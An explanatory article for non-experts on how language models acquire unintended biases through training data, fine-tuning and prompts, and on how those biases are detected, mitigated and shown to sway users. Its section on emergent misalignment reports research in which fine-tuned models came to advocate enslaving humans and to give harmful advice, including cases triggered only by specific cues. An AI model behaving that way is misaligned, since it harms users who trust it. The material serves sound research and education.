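# How non-experts can find and understand the biases a language model has learned

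## What is a learned bias, and who needs to find it?

A learned bias is a systematic tendency that a language model acquired from its training data or instructions, and that the model's owner did not intend or does not know about. Some learned biases are social stereotypes, such as treating every professor as a man. A model may also have biases unrelated to groups of people, such as favouring longer answers regardless of quality or mentioning goblins in its metaphors. Many of the people who now encounter learned biases are non-researchers who adapt models to their own work, write instructions for them, or rely on their answers. A non-expert here means someone without training in machine learning, who may well be an expert in medicine, law or discrimination.

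### How a model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The process repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the answer.

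Because a model draws its answers at random, one prompt can yield many different answers. The bias is in the probabilities behind those answers, which makes it harder to see than in a program with fixed replies. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a professor with "he" four times in five and "she" once in five. About one in five users who try the sentence once will get "she" and notice nothing. The rest will get "he", but they can't tell from that one answer whether its probability was 80% or 50%.

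The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Training sets them automatically, so an owner who suspects a bias cannot find a line of code that causes it.

### What shapes the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token in an enormous body of text, drawn mainly from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. A model learns a great deal this way, for example that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can also learn that a professor is a "he", if enough sentences in the text refer to professors that way. Pretraining reinforces both associations because both help predict the next token.

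Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights again. Developers do it because a model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity instead of answering. Developers first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

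These stages need not all happen in one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that different developers sometimes undertake different ones, and that pretraining is much the hungrier for computing power. An outsider can therefore take a finished model and carry on. It is often worth doing: as Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, explain, a general model fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset can outperform one built from scratch for the task. The model as it stood before a given fine-tuning is the base model. (Developers often keep that term for the product of pretraining alone, but a customer's base model may be one that its developer has already fine-tuned.)

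A developer can also fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. The usual kind is called LoRA. Google Cloud recommends it in a tutorial because it drastically cuts the number of weights to train, so a model with seven billion weights can be fine-tuned on smaller, cheaper chips. An adapter also helps anyone looking for a bias, because removing it leaves the base model to compare with.

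A prompt, by contrast, is the text the model receives at the time of use, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Besides the user's question, it usually contains standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the service adds before the user's text without showing them. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. A prompt may also include worked examples, which are sample questions with answers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, these seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer. Even examples with wrong answers can improve results, while too many examples make the model fit those exact examples. The model may therefore also pick up an accidental feature of the examples, but the effect ends with the conversation. Rewriting the prompt removes a bias that came from it, but not a bias in the weights, which persists across conversations.

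### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, "bias" is a neutral term for a deviation from some standard. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) traces a narrower sense in computer science to 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the word to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This narrower sense is social bias, which Gallegos and colleagues define as differences in treatment or outcome between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They include both representational harms, such as stereotypes and derogatory language, and allocational harms, meaning discrimination in areas such as hiring.

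In the broad sense, a learned bias is any unintended pattern. One possible source is a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and most of its urgent examples came in through a night-time form that adds the words "out of hours". The model can score well by relying on those words, but it may then rate chest pain reported at noon as routine. That mistake could do serious harm even though it has nothing to do with social groups. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, warn in a footnote that some algorithmic harms are not biases and some biases are harmless.

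Researchers often study the two senses separately. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on bias in AI systems and deliberately excludes work on patterns unrelated to human identity, such as a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list. Of those 189 papers, 155 gave no working definition of bias, and 151 dealt with gender, far more than dealt with any other trait.

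The missing definitions matter because a deviation can only be identified against a standard. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that people who call a model biased seldom name their standard, and that no neutral standard exists for open-ended conversation and writing. They would rather ask what position a model's output reflects. Their objection is stronger for a general chatbot than for a model adapted for a purpose, because the adapted model can be compared with what its owner wanted. The clinic, for example, wanted a measure of urgency and got a measure of the time of day. This comparison can't settle whether a model is fair, though, because an owner may be content with an unfair one. The standard for fairness has to come from the law or from the people the model affects.

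A tool built to find bias in one sense can easily miss bias in the other. *BiasScope* (2026) lists the biases of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from China, when it is used as a judge to score other models' answers. For example, it prefers answers that look precise, even when the precision is false, and it prefers certain formatting even when the content is identical. A counterfactual test that swaps a man's name for a woman's and compares the scores would detect neither preference, because only the name differs between the two versions.

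Another kind of tool asks a model the same open question many times and looks for an answer that keeps coming back. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives instructions for such a search, which targets a preference that researchers planted in a model by fine-tuning. The preference could be for a food, a brand, an animal or a colour, none of which a test of social groups would cover. The method works well for a model that keeps naming one drink. It would probably miss a model that writes slightly less enthusiastic job references for women than for men, because each reference reads well by itself and the bias shows only when someone compares them.

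### Who is looking, and what they can see

Someone who fine-tunes a model through a ready-made service can see the training examples and the model's answers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that the job requires little else. The customer picks a base model in a web console, uploads a file of examples (at least 100 to 500, for best results) and presses a button. The guide advises leaving the technical settings alone the first time. In the notebook version of the service, the customer also gets training metrics, a summary of the dataset and a page for chatting with the new model. Customers can add an automatic evaluation, but they have to specify what it should measure, such as fluency, so it doesn't help them find a bias they don't suspect.

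OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will take no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. An owner who discovers a bias in one of these models after the January cutoff will be able to change the prompt but not retrain the model through OpenAI.

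People who write prompts for an application see the outputs, but often only their own part of the prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's developer writes some instructions, the company that builds the application adds more, and each party typically sees only what it wrote. The study also tested whether the placement of information matters, using six commercial models and 50 demographic groups. It named the group either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models described groups with more bias when the group was named in the system prompt. A prompt writer who checks only the wording would miss this bias, because even harmless wording can lead to more biased output depending on where it is placed.

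An ordinary user sees only the model's outputs. Asking the model for its instructions is unreliable, as Neumann and colleagues note, because some providers tell their models to keep them confidential. But users still notice biases. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers asked people of different genders about the biases they had encountered in ChatGPT. The answers covered both senses of "bias", including reports of bias against non-binary people and complaints that ChatGPT used formal logic unnecessarily or corrected slang unasked. Such reports can reveal biases that a planned audit misses. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent many months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

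Specialists and community members are also asked to judge models. They see only what the organiser shows them, and the usual tools show them little that they can use. In *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science*, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2023) argue that most such tools exclude the people who know most about discrimination, because the tools require programming or statistics. Working from Argentina, they developed a tool called EDIA through workshops with such experts, and replaced terms like "vector" and "cosine" with "word" and "similar". The experts gave high priority to knowing where the training data came from, which a model's output could not tell them. EDIA could provide this because it worked with older, simpler models and a text collection that its makers had available. This information is harder to get for today's leading models. The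 *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent.

### Detecting, explaining and tracing

Finding a bias can mean detecting it (establishing that a tendency exists), explaining it (putting into words what the tendency is and when it appears), or tracing it to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which these steps happened months apart.

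After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include the word in their checks. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word count was enough to detect the habit, but OpenAI found an explanation only with a later model, GPT-5.4, when it saw that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Even "the model mentions goblins" was too narrow a description, because the habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

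To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, a score that training uses to strengthen some answers over others, was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It gave the creature versions higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. Users could detect this bias, and one who switched between personalities might have partly explained it, but nobody outside the company could have traced it to the reward signal. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone knew the cause and showed the same affinity for creature words, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins.

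People can look for evidence of a bias in three places. The first is the training data or the prompt, where the pattern may be easy to see. For example, a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins. The second is the model's outputs, which show what the model does, but only for the prompts that somebody thinks to try. The third is the model's internal states, or activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each position in the text.

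A model can hold a bias internally that its outputs do not show. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) located the part of several open models' activations that represents how expert the user is. The user's gender, race and social class shifted this representation, even in cases where tests of the answers detected no difference between groups. Altering the representation directly changed how the models answered questions and how they behaved in a hiring task. Because the researchers induced these changes, the experiment does not show how often the hidden association would affect the models' behaviour in normal use. None of the four kinds of non-expert could have run this check unaided, since it requires access to the model's weights, and software that turns the activations into something a person can read.

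## How does a model learn a bias nobody meant to teach it?

Training makes the right answer to each example more probable, but it does not record why the answer is right. It therefore strengthens accidental cues, such as the clinic's "out of hours", along with any real grasp of the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training updates, which cannot separate the part of the signal that makes a task learnable from the part that merely accompanied it in the data.

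### A rule that scores 90%

Suppose an office fine-tunes a model to pick out urgent letters, using 1,000 old letters, 500 of them urgent. Most of the urgent letters came from solicitors and were formal, while most of the others were informal.

| | Formal | Informal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | 450 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 50 | 450 |

A model that ignores the content and calls every formal letter urgent, and every other letter not urgent, would be right about 450 urgent letters and 450 others, which is 90% of the total. As is usual, the office tests the model on letters it kept out of training, but those letters have the same skew, so the model scores 90% again.

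The model stays the same, and its score falls only when the letters change. If members of the public start writing in, and their tone has no connection with urgency, the rule scores 50%. If every urgent letter is informal and every other letter is formal, it scores 0%.

The original letters did contain the evidence, because the tone rule gets all 100 of the letters that break the pattern wrong. But an owner who doesn't already suspect tone has no reason to score those letters separately, and sees only a good average.

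Those 100 letters are also the only ones that push training away from the rule. A real model may rely partly on tone and partly on content, and the damage varies. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation, using three training methods on tasks such as mathematics and answering questions about a document. The models did worse at 90% "often but not always", and no method was best in every case.

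In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned a small model on film reviews, putting a marker in front of every negative review and no positive ones. Before this fine-tuning, the model judged reviews with about 87% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was about 51%, roughly chance, on a balanced test set where the marker no longer predicted the answer. The model had learned to rely on the marker instead of the skill it had before.

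Large developers have the same problem, because they assemble their training data from many collections, each with its own quirks. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a set of unusually formal coding exercises, which may teach a model to treat formal language as a request for code. They also found odd behaviour in leading models from late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 could treat a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

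To find such cases, Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that triggered a particular fault, and checked the 75 results for each model. When the fault was wrongly contradicting the user, 52% of the results were real failures for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.5. The search kept the prompts that best triggered the fault, so these figures don't measure how often users run into it. The failures weren't flukes of wording, though. When the researchers rephrased the prompts and sampled many new answers, typically tens of percent of those answers showed the same failure.

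### Sentence structure in place of subject matter

A model can also rely on a feature that few people would think to check, such as the order of parts of speech in a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 factual statements in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For example, statements about which country a place is in always followed one pattern, and statements about a work's genre followed another. They then tested the models on each kind of fact using a pattern that belonged to another kind.

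The models were right 92% to 94% of the time with the usual pattern but 40% to 51% of the time with a borrowed one, where the largest model did worst. The researchers also kept the usual pattern and swapped key words for their opposites. This should have made the original answer wrong, but the models still gave it 90% to 93% of the time.

However, when the researchers filled the pattern with random words, the models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical.

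The researchers planted this correlation, so their experiment shows that models can learn it. They have weaker evidence that commercial models have learned it. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages with synonyms in place of the original words, its accuracy fell from 69% on familiar patterns to 36% on unfamiliar ones. But the study counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which makes some drop likely whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues also say they can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on the data in question.

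### Financial advice that moved a model's politics

The examples so far concern mistakes on the task itself, which a better test of the task could reveal. Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects that the training data never covered. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with posts about personal finance from the discussion site Reddit. They had GPT-4o label the political lean of 16,358 documents and kept all 2,385 that it classified as right-leaning. They then added 1,022 neutral documents, so 70% of the 3,407 documents in the training set were right-leaning. Real people wrote the text, but the researchers made the skew much stronger than in the source.

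They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on this set. Then they had it write 600 continuations on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. GPT-4o scored each one as 1 for right-leaning, 0 for left-leaning and 0.5 for neutral or mixed. It also rated the substance of the model's financial advice from 0 to 5, ignoring tone and politics. The table gives the averages, including those for GRASP, the researchers' method for preventing the drift.

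| Model | Political score | Financial substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| After fine-tuning with GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the political score by 0.137, and the change is visible in individual answers. Given the opening "The proper role of government in people's lives is", the original model wrote something like a civics textbook, while the fine-tuned model wrote that some legislators were trying to force socialism on all Americans.

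On this scale, though, the fine-tuned model's average is closer to the midpoint of 0.5 than the base model's, so someone who saw only that average might call the fine-tuned model more balanced. You can see the drift only by comparing the two models. It counts as a learned bias because nobody who wants financial advice has asked for the model's politics to change.

GRASP works on the adapter that fine-tuning produces. Here the adapter changed the model in 196 places, and the change in each place is a grid of numbers, ΔW. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the grid as a sum of simple components, from strongest to weakest:

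ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v is a pattern that the component responds to, u is the direction in which it pushes the model's computation, and σ is its strength. The method assumes that the strongest component carries the unwanted factor. The reasoning is that the model learns something different from questions about mortgages, taxes and pensions, so the effect of the real task spreads over many components. A political slant pushes the model the same way in example after example, and those pushes add up in one component. In the Reddit experiment, the strongest component accounted for an average of 63% of the variation in the weight changes.

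The procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Record u₁ and v₁ in each place, and throw the adapter away.
3. Fine-tune again from the start. At every step, subtract from the proposed update g the part that lies along the recorded component: g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ.

This last operation is called projecting out a direction. It stops the model from learning to rely more on the unwanted factor, but doesn't remove what the base model had already learned about it. The model may still need that information, for example to recognise a right-wing argument in order to summarise it.

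GRASP cut the drift from 0.137 to 0.061, leaving a little under half of it. Financial substance recovered only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.99, well below the model's score of 1.69 before fine-tuning. On both measures, this particular model was better before it was fine-tuned. A larger model with better data might benefit more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The method also depends on the unwanted factor being the strongest thing in the update. If the task is simple and uniform, the strongest component could be the task itself. Sun and Troitskii removed shortcuts by doing nearly the reverse, so the assumption doesn't hold everywhere. They kept the strongest 5% to 20% of the components and deleted the rest, with no retraining. In one of their tasks, a model had to spot toxic comments in data where mentions of certain groups often came with the label "toxic". They measured the gap in accuracy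 between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it. Across three models and four tasks, the gap shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

The two results may be compatible. Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights and found that adapters didn't show the same structure, whereas GRASP works on adapters. The shortcuts Sun and Troitskii studied were also weaker and less consistent than a slant that runs through 70% of the documents. But an owner can't tell in advance which end of the list holds the bias, and needs a test for that bias to find out whether the removal worked. Neither method provides a description of what it has removed. Both also require access to the weights, which a customer of a ready-made fine-tuning service may not have.

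Another approach is to break the correlation in the examples before training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested this on logic and cause-and-effect problems, where a model may choose an answer because it has often seen two events mentioned together, such as smoking and lung cancer. They had another model replace each event with a randomly chosen capital letter, so that only the logic of the problem could lead to the answer. Small models trained on just 100 such examples did better than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and better than some larger models, on problems unlike those in training. The technique suits shortcuts that depend on names and events, but it would not help with a bias that depends on tone, such as the tone of a written letter.

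### Emergent misalignment

The most extreme known case of narrow training with broad effects is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, to praise Nazi ideology and to give harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. On selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

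Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. As in the letters example, the model learned two things that all its training answers had in common. They were insecure code, and they looked like the work of someone acting in bad faith.

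Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Several groups have found a direction in the activations that resembles a malicious character, and say that fine-tuning strengthens it. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the base model's activations, and found that closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also changed the format of the training examples but not the content, such as by turning medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If fine-tuning changed the model's whole character, format should matter less than that. Their results also suggest that a worried owner should first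 try the questions that most resemble the training data.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard questions can miss misaligned behavior a model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

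They found the same when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a standing instruction asked for answers in the form of program code. As with the letters, the test missed the bias because it didn't include the cases in which the bias appears. Such dilution is likely in practice, since a few bad examples are usually mixed in with many good ones.

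### Bias that comes from the prompt

A prompt can bias a model's answers without any training, because the model continues whatever text it receives, including any worked examples. If most of the examples end in "Yes", the model is more likely to answer "Yes" to the next one.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) recounts the first evidence, from 2021 and 2022, that the examples in a prompt can bias a model. GPT-3 leaned towards whichever label was most common among its examples. The mix of labels affected the output more than whether the labels were correct, and changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy by up to 30 points. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2023 study which found that ChatGPT favoured labels that came earlier in the list of options.

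Ahmad and colleagues then tested how the balance of examples affects Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used it to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones, and changed only the four worked examples in Llama's prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. With two "Yes" and two "No" examples, Llama accepted about 55%. With three "Yes" examples out of four, it accepted 86%, and nearly all its errors were accepting wrong answers. Three "No" examples had no comparable effect, and Llama accepted 58%.

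A second set of videos gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that the judge already tended to accept, so the "Yes" examples strengthened that tendency. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples was skewed towards "Yes", and it also had a different mix of question types. The risk is still practical, because people who write prompts tend to pick good answers as examples. Balancing the examples isn't enough to make the prompt neutral, either. When Ahmad and colleagues gave the whole system a single worked example, its score ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example they drew.

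Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the most extreme imbalance, with eight examples that all carried the same label. Six small models that had only been pretrained had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When every example was labelled "cat", they recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. Replacing just one of the eight "cat" examples with a "dog" example raised the share of dogs that Qwen3-8B recognised from zero to 42%.

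In one of the smaller models, Liu found that the middle layers still represented the correct answer, but the examples caused later layers to override it. Most people use models that have had further training and receive prompts in a chat format. In one such model, the chat format reduced the loss of accuracy to 18 points, though the benefit varied between model families.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the examples. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that reworded a neutral choice between A and B as a yes-or-no question with the same meaning. In English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. People tend to have the opposite bias and agree with whatever they are asked.

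Wording also affects measurements of social bias. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a text doesn't give the answer. A score of zero means no lean either way. GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings of the same test. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one wording and the most biased under another, although a software change between those runs may have contributed. A bias score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and comparing two models is fair only if both received the same prompt.

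The stereotyping persisted with all of these wordings. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for an unrelated bias, the tendency of models to give kinder answers than people do. The bias varied in size but was present whether the researchers asked models to answer as themselves, play a character or predict what a person would say.

Telling a model not to be biased may do little to reduce its bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this on ChatGPT and Gemini, which tend to associate themselves with better qualities than their rivals. The researchers told each model in its system prompt to be "neutral and unbiased", and found very little evidence that it helped.

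## What harm follows when a learned bias goes unnoticed?

Someone who doesn't notice that an answer is slanted has no reason to discount it, correct it or complain, and may adopt the slant as their own opinion or act on it in a decision about another person. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by deliberately building a bias into an assistant and recording how people respond. These experiments can show that a bias changes what people think or decide, but the bias is artificial. Incidents in released products involve real learned biases, but the published accounts rarely measure how the bias affected users.

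### Writing assistants that moved people's opinions

Many email and word-processing programs use language models to suggest how a sentence might continue. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether slanted suggestions change what the writer thinks. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

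In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. As they typed, it offered phrases of about 24 words, which they could insert by pressing tab. One comparison group wrote without help. Another had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

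Everyone then rated their opinion from 1 to 5, along with their opinions on unrelated topics included to hide the purpose of the study. On average, people who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. About half of the assistant's users may have moved by a full point, or most may have moved a little.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so the shift didn't come only from learning new arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of it came from the assistant leading people to write slanted views themselves. Yet about 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They may have put its ideas into their own words. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, whereas the researchers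 assigned the assistant at random.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's views before and after. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

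Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most firmly denied that it had influenced them. The rest may not have noticed the slant either, since someone can find a suggestion unreasonable for other reasons.

The researchers also told some participants about the bias before they started writing, and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. This surprised the team, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. The warnings may have failed because a general warning leaves people to work out which suggestions are slanted, and how. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear alongside the suggestions to work, but the team hasn't tested this yet. Until someone shows that such a warning works, an owner who discovers a slant in a writing tool has good reason to fix the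 tool instead of adding a disclaimer.

Because the researchers measured opinions just after the task, they can't say whether the shift lasts for weeks. Repeated use might add to it, or people might grow used to the suggestions and ignore them. The cause is also uncertain. The slanted arguments may have become easier to recall, or people may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written. They may also have adjusted their survey answers to match their essays, in which case their beliefs shifted less than their answers did.

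Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The experiments don't show that a writing assistant could do this, since nobody tracked how the participants later voted. The researchers also told the assistant which side to take, whereas an accidental slant, like the political drift of the model trained on financial posts, might be weaker or appear in fewer suggestions.

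### Following biased advice in hiring

Employers who use AI to screen job applicants usually keep a person in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That review protects applicants from a biased model only if the reviewer corrects for the bias.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do by having 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then picked three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had similar qualifications, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so that the researchers could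 discard rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one racial group by two to one.

Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other rounds, they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but were set by the researchers. For the "moderate" bias, the researchers ran CVs through three real language models, measured how often the models favoured White candidates, and recommended White candidates at the same rate. They also reversed this bias and created a severe version in which the advice favoured only one group. The table shows the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

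| Advice | Share of advice favouring White candidates | Probability that a participant picked mostly White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants favoured neither group. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, so human review did not correct it. They departed from the advice to a statistically significant degree only when it was severely biased, and even then they followed it in about 90% of their choices, or about 85% for low-status jobs such as housekeeper and usher. These departures may not reflect resistance to an obvious bias, because when the advice favours one group every time, any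 careless or random choice counts as a departure.

A low opinion of the advice gave limited protection against its bias. When the system recommended no White candidates for a high-status job, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. People who called the advice unimportant largely ignored severe bias that matched common stereotypes, changing their choices by only 4% on average, but they changed their choices by 49.3% when the severe bias ran against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

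Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting task, used in some workplace training, measures how readily a person links a group with an idea such as high status. Participants who took it first selected candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype about 13% more often than those who didn't. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for using the test in training.

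The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in a real office. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter with one clearly better candidate might overrule it. The participants were also online volunteers, mostly with little experience of hiring, although experience made no detectable difference. The results also don't show how many of them noticed the racial pattern. Each saw only a few rounds, and the researchers had told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

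People followed advice less often in a different experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing an algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds 32.72% of the time. Committing to an answer first may have helped them resist the advice, though the two experiments' tasks are too different to be sure. Naaman follows a similar rule when writing, and turns to AI for help only after putting down some thoughts of his own. But answering first didn't fully protect participants, because working with the biased algorithm still increased their own bias.

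### Biases that direct questions miss

An employer could detect the bias in the hiring experiment by counting recommendations. Other biases don't appear when someone asks a model directly about a group. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for them with a word association test that an earlier team adapted from the version for people. The model has to label each word in a list with one of two groups.

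Suppose the groups are men and women, and the list has ten words about careers and ten about the home. The score is the share of career words that the model paired with men, plus the share of home words that it paired with women, minus 1. A model that pairs nine career words with men and eight home words with women scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A model that leans neither way scores 0, and one that always follows the stereotype scores 1. With this method, the earlier team found systematic stereotypes in models that had shown little bias when asked directly.

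Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The study found that this lowered the stereotype scores of some models but not others, so an owner can't assume that it removes the stereotypes. But the scores don't measure harm. A model could pair words in a stereotyped way and still rank job applicants fairly. Similarly, the hidden associations that Fuentes and Mueller found in models' activations don't necessarily affect every answer. A high score is a reason to test the decisions that the model makes or advises on.

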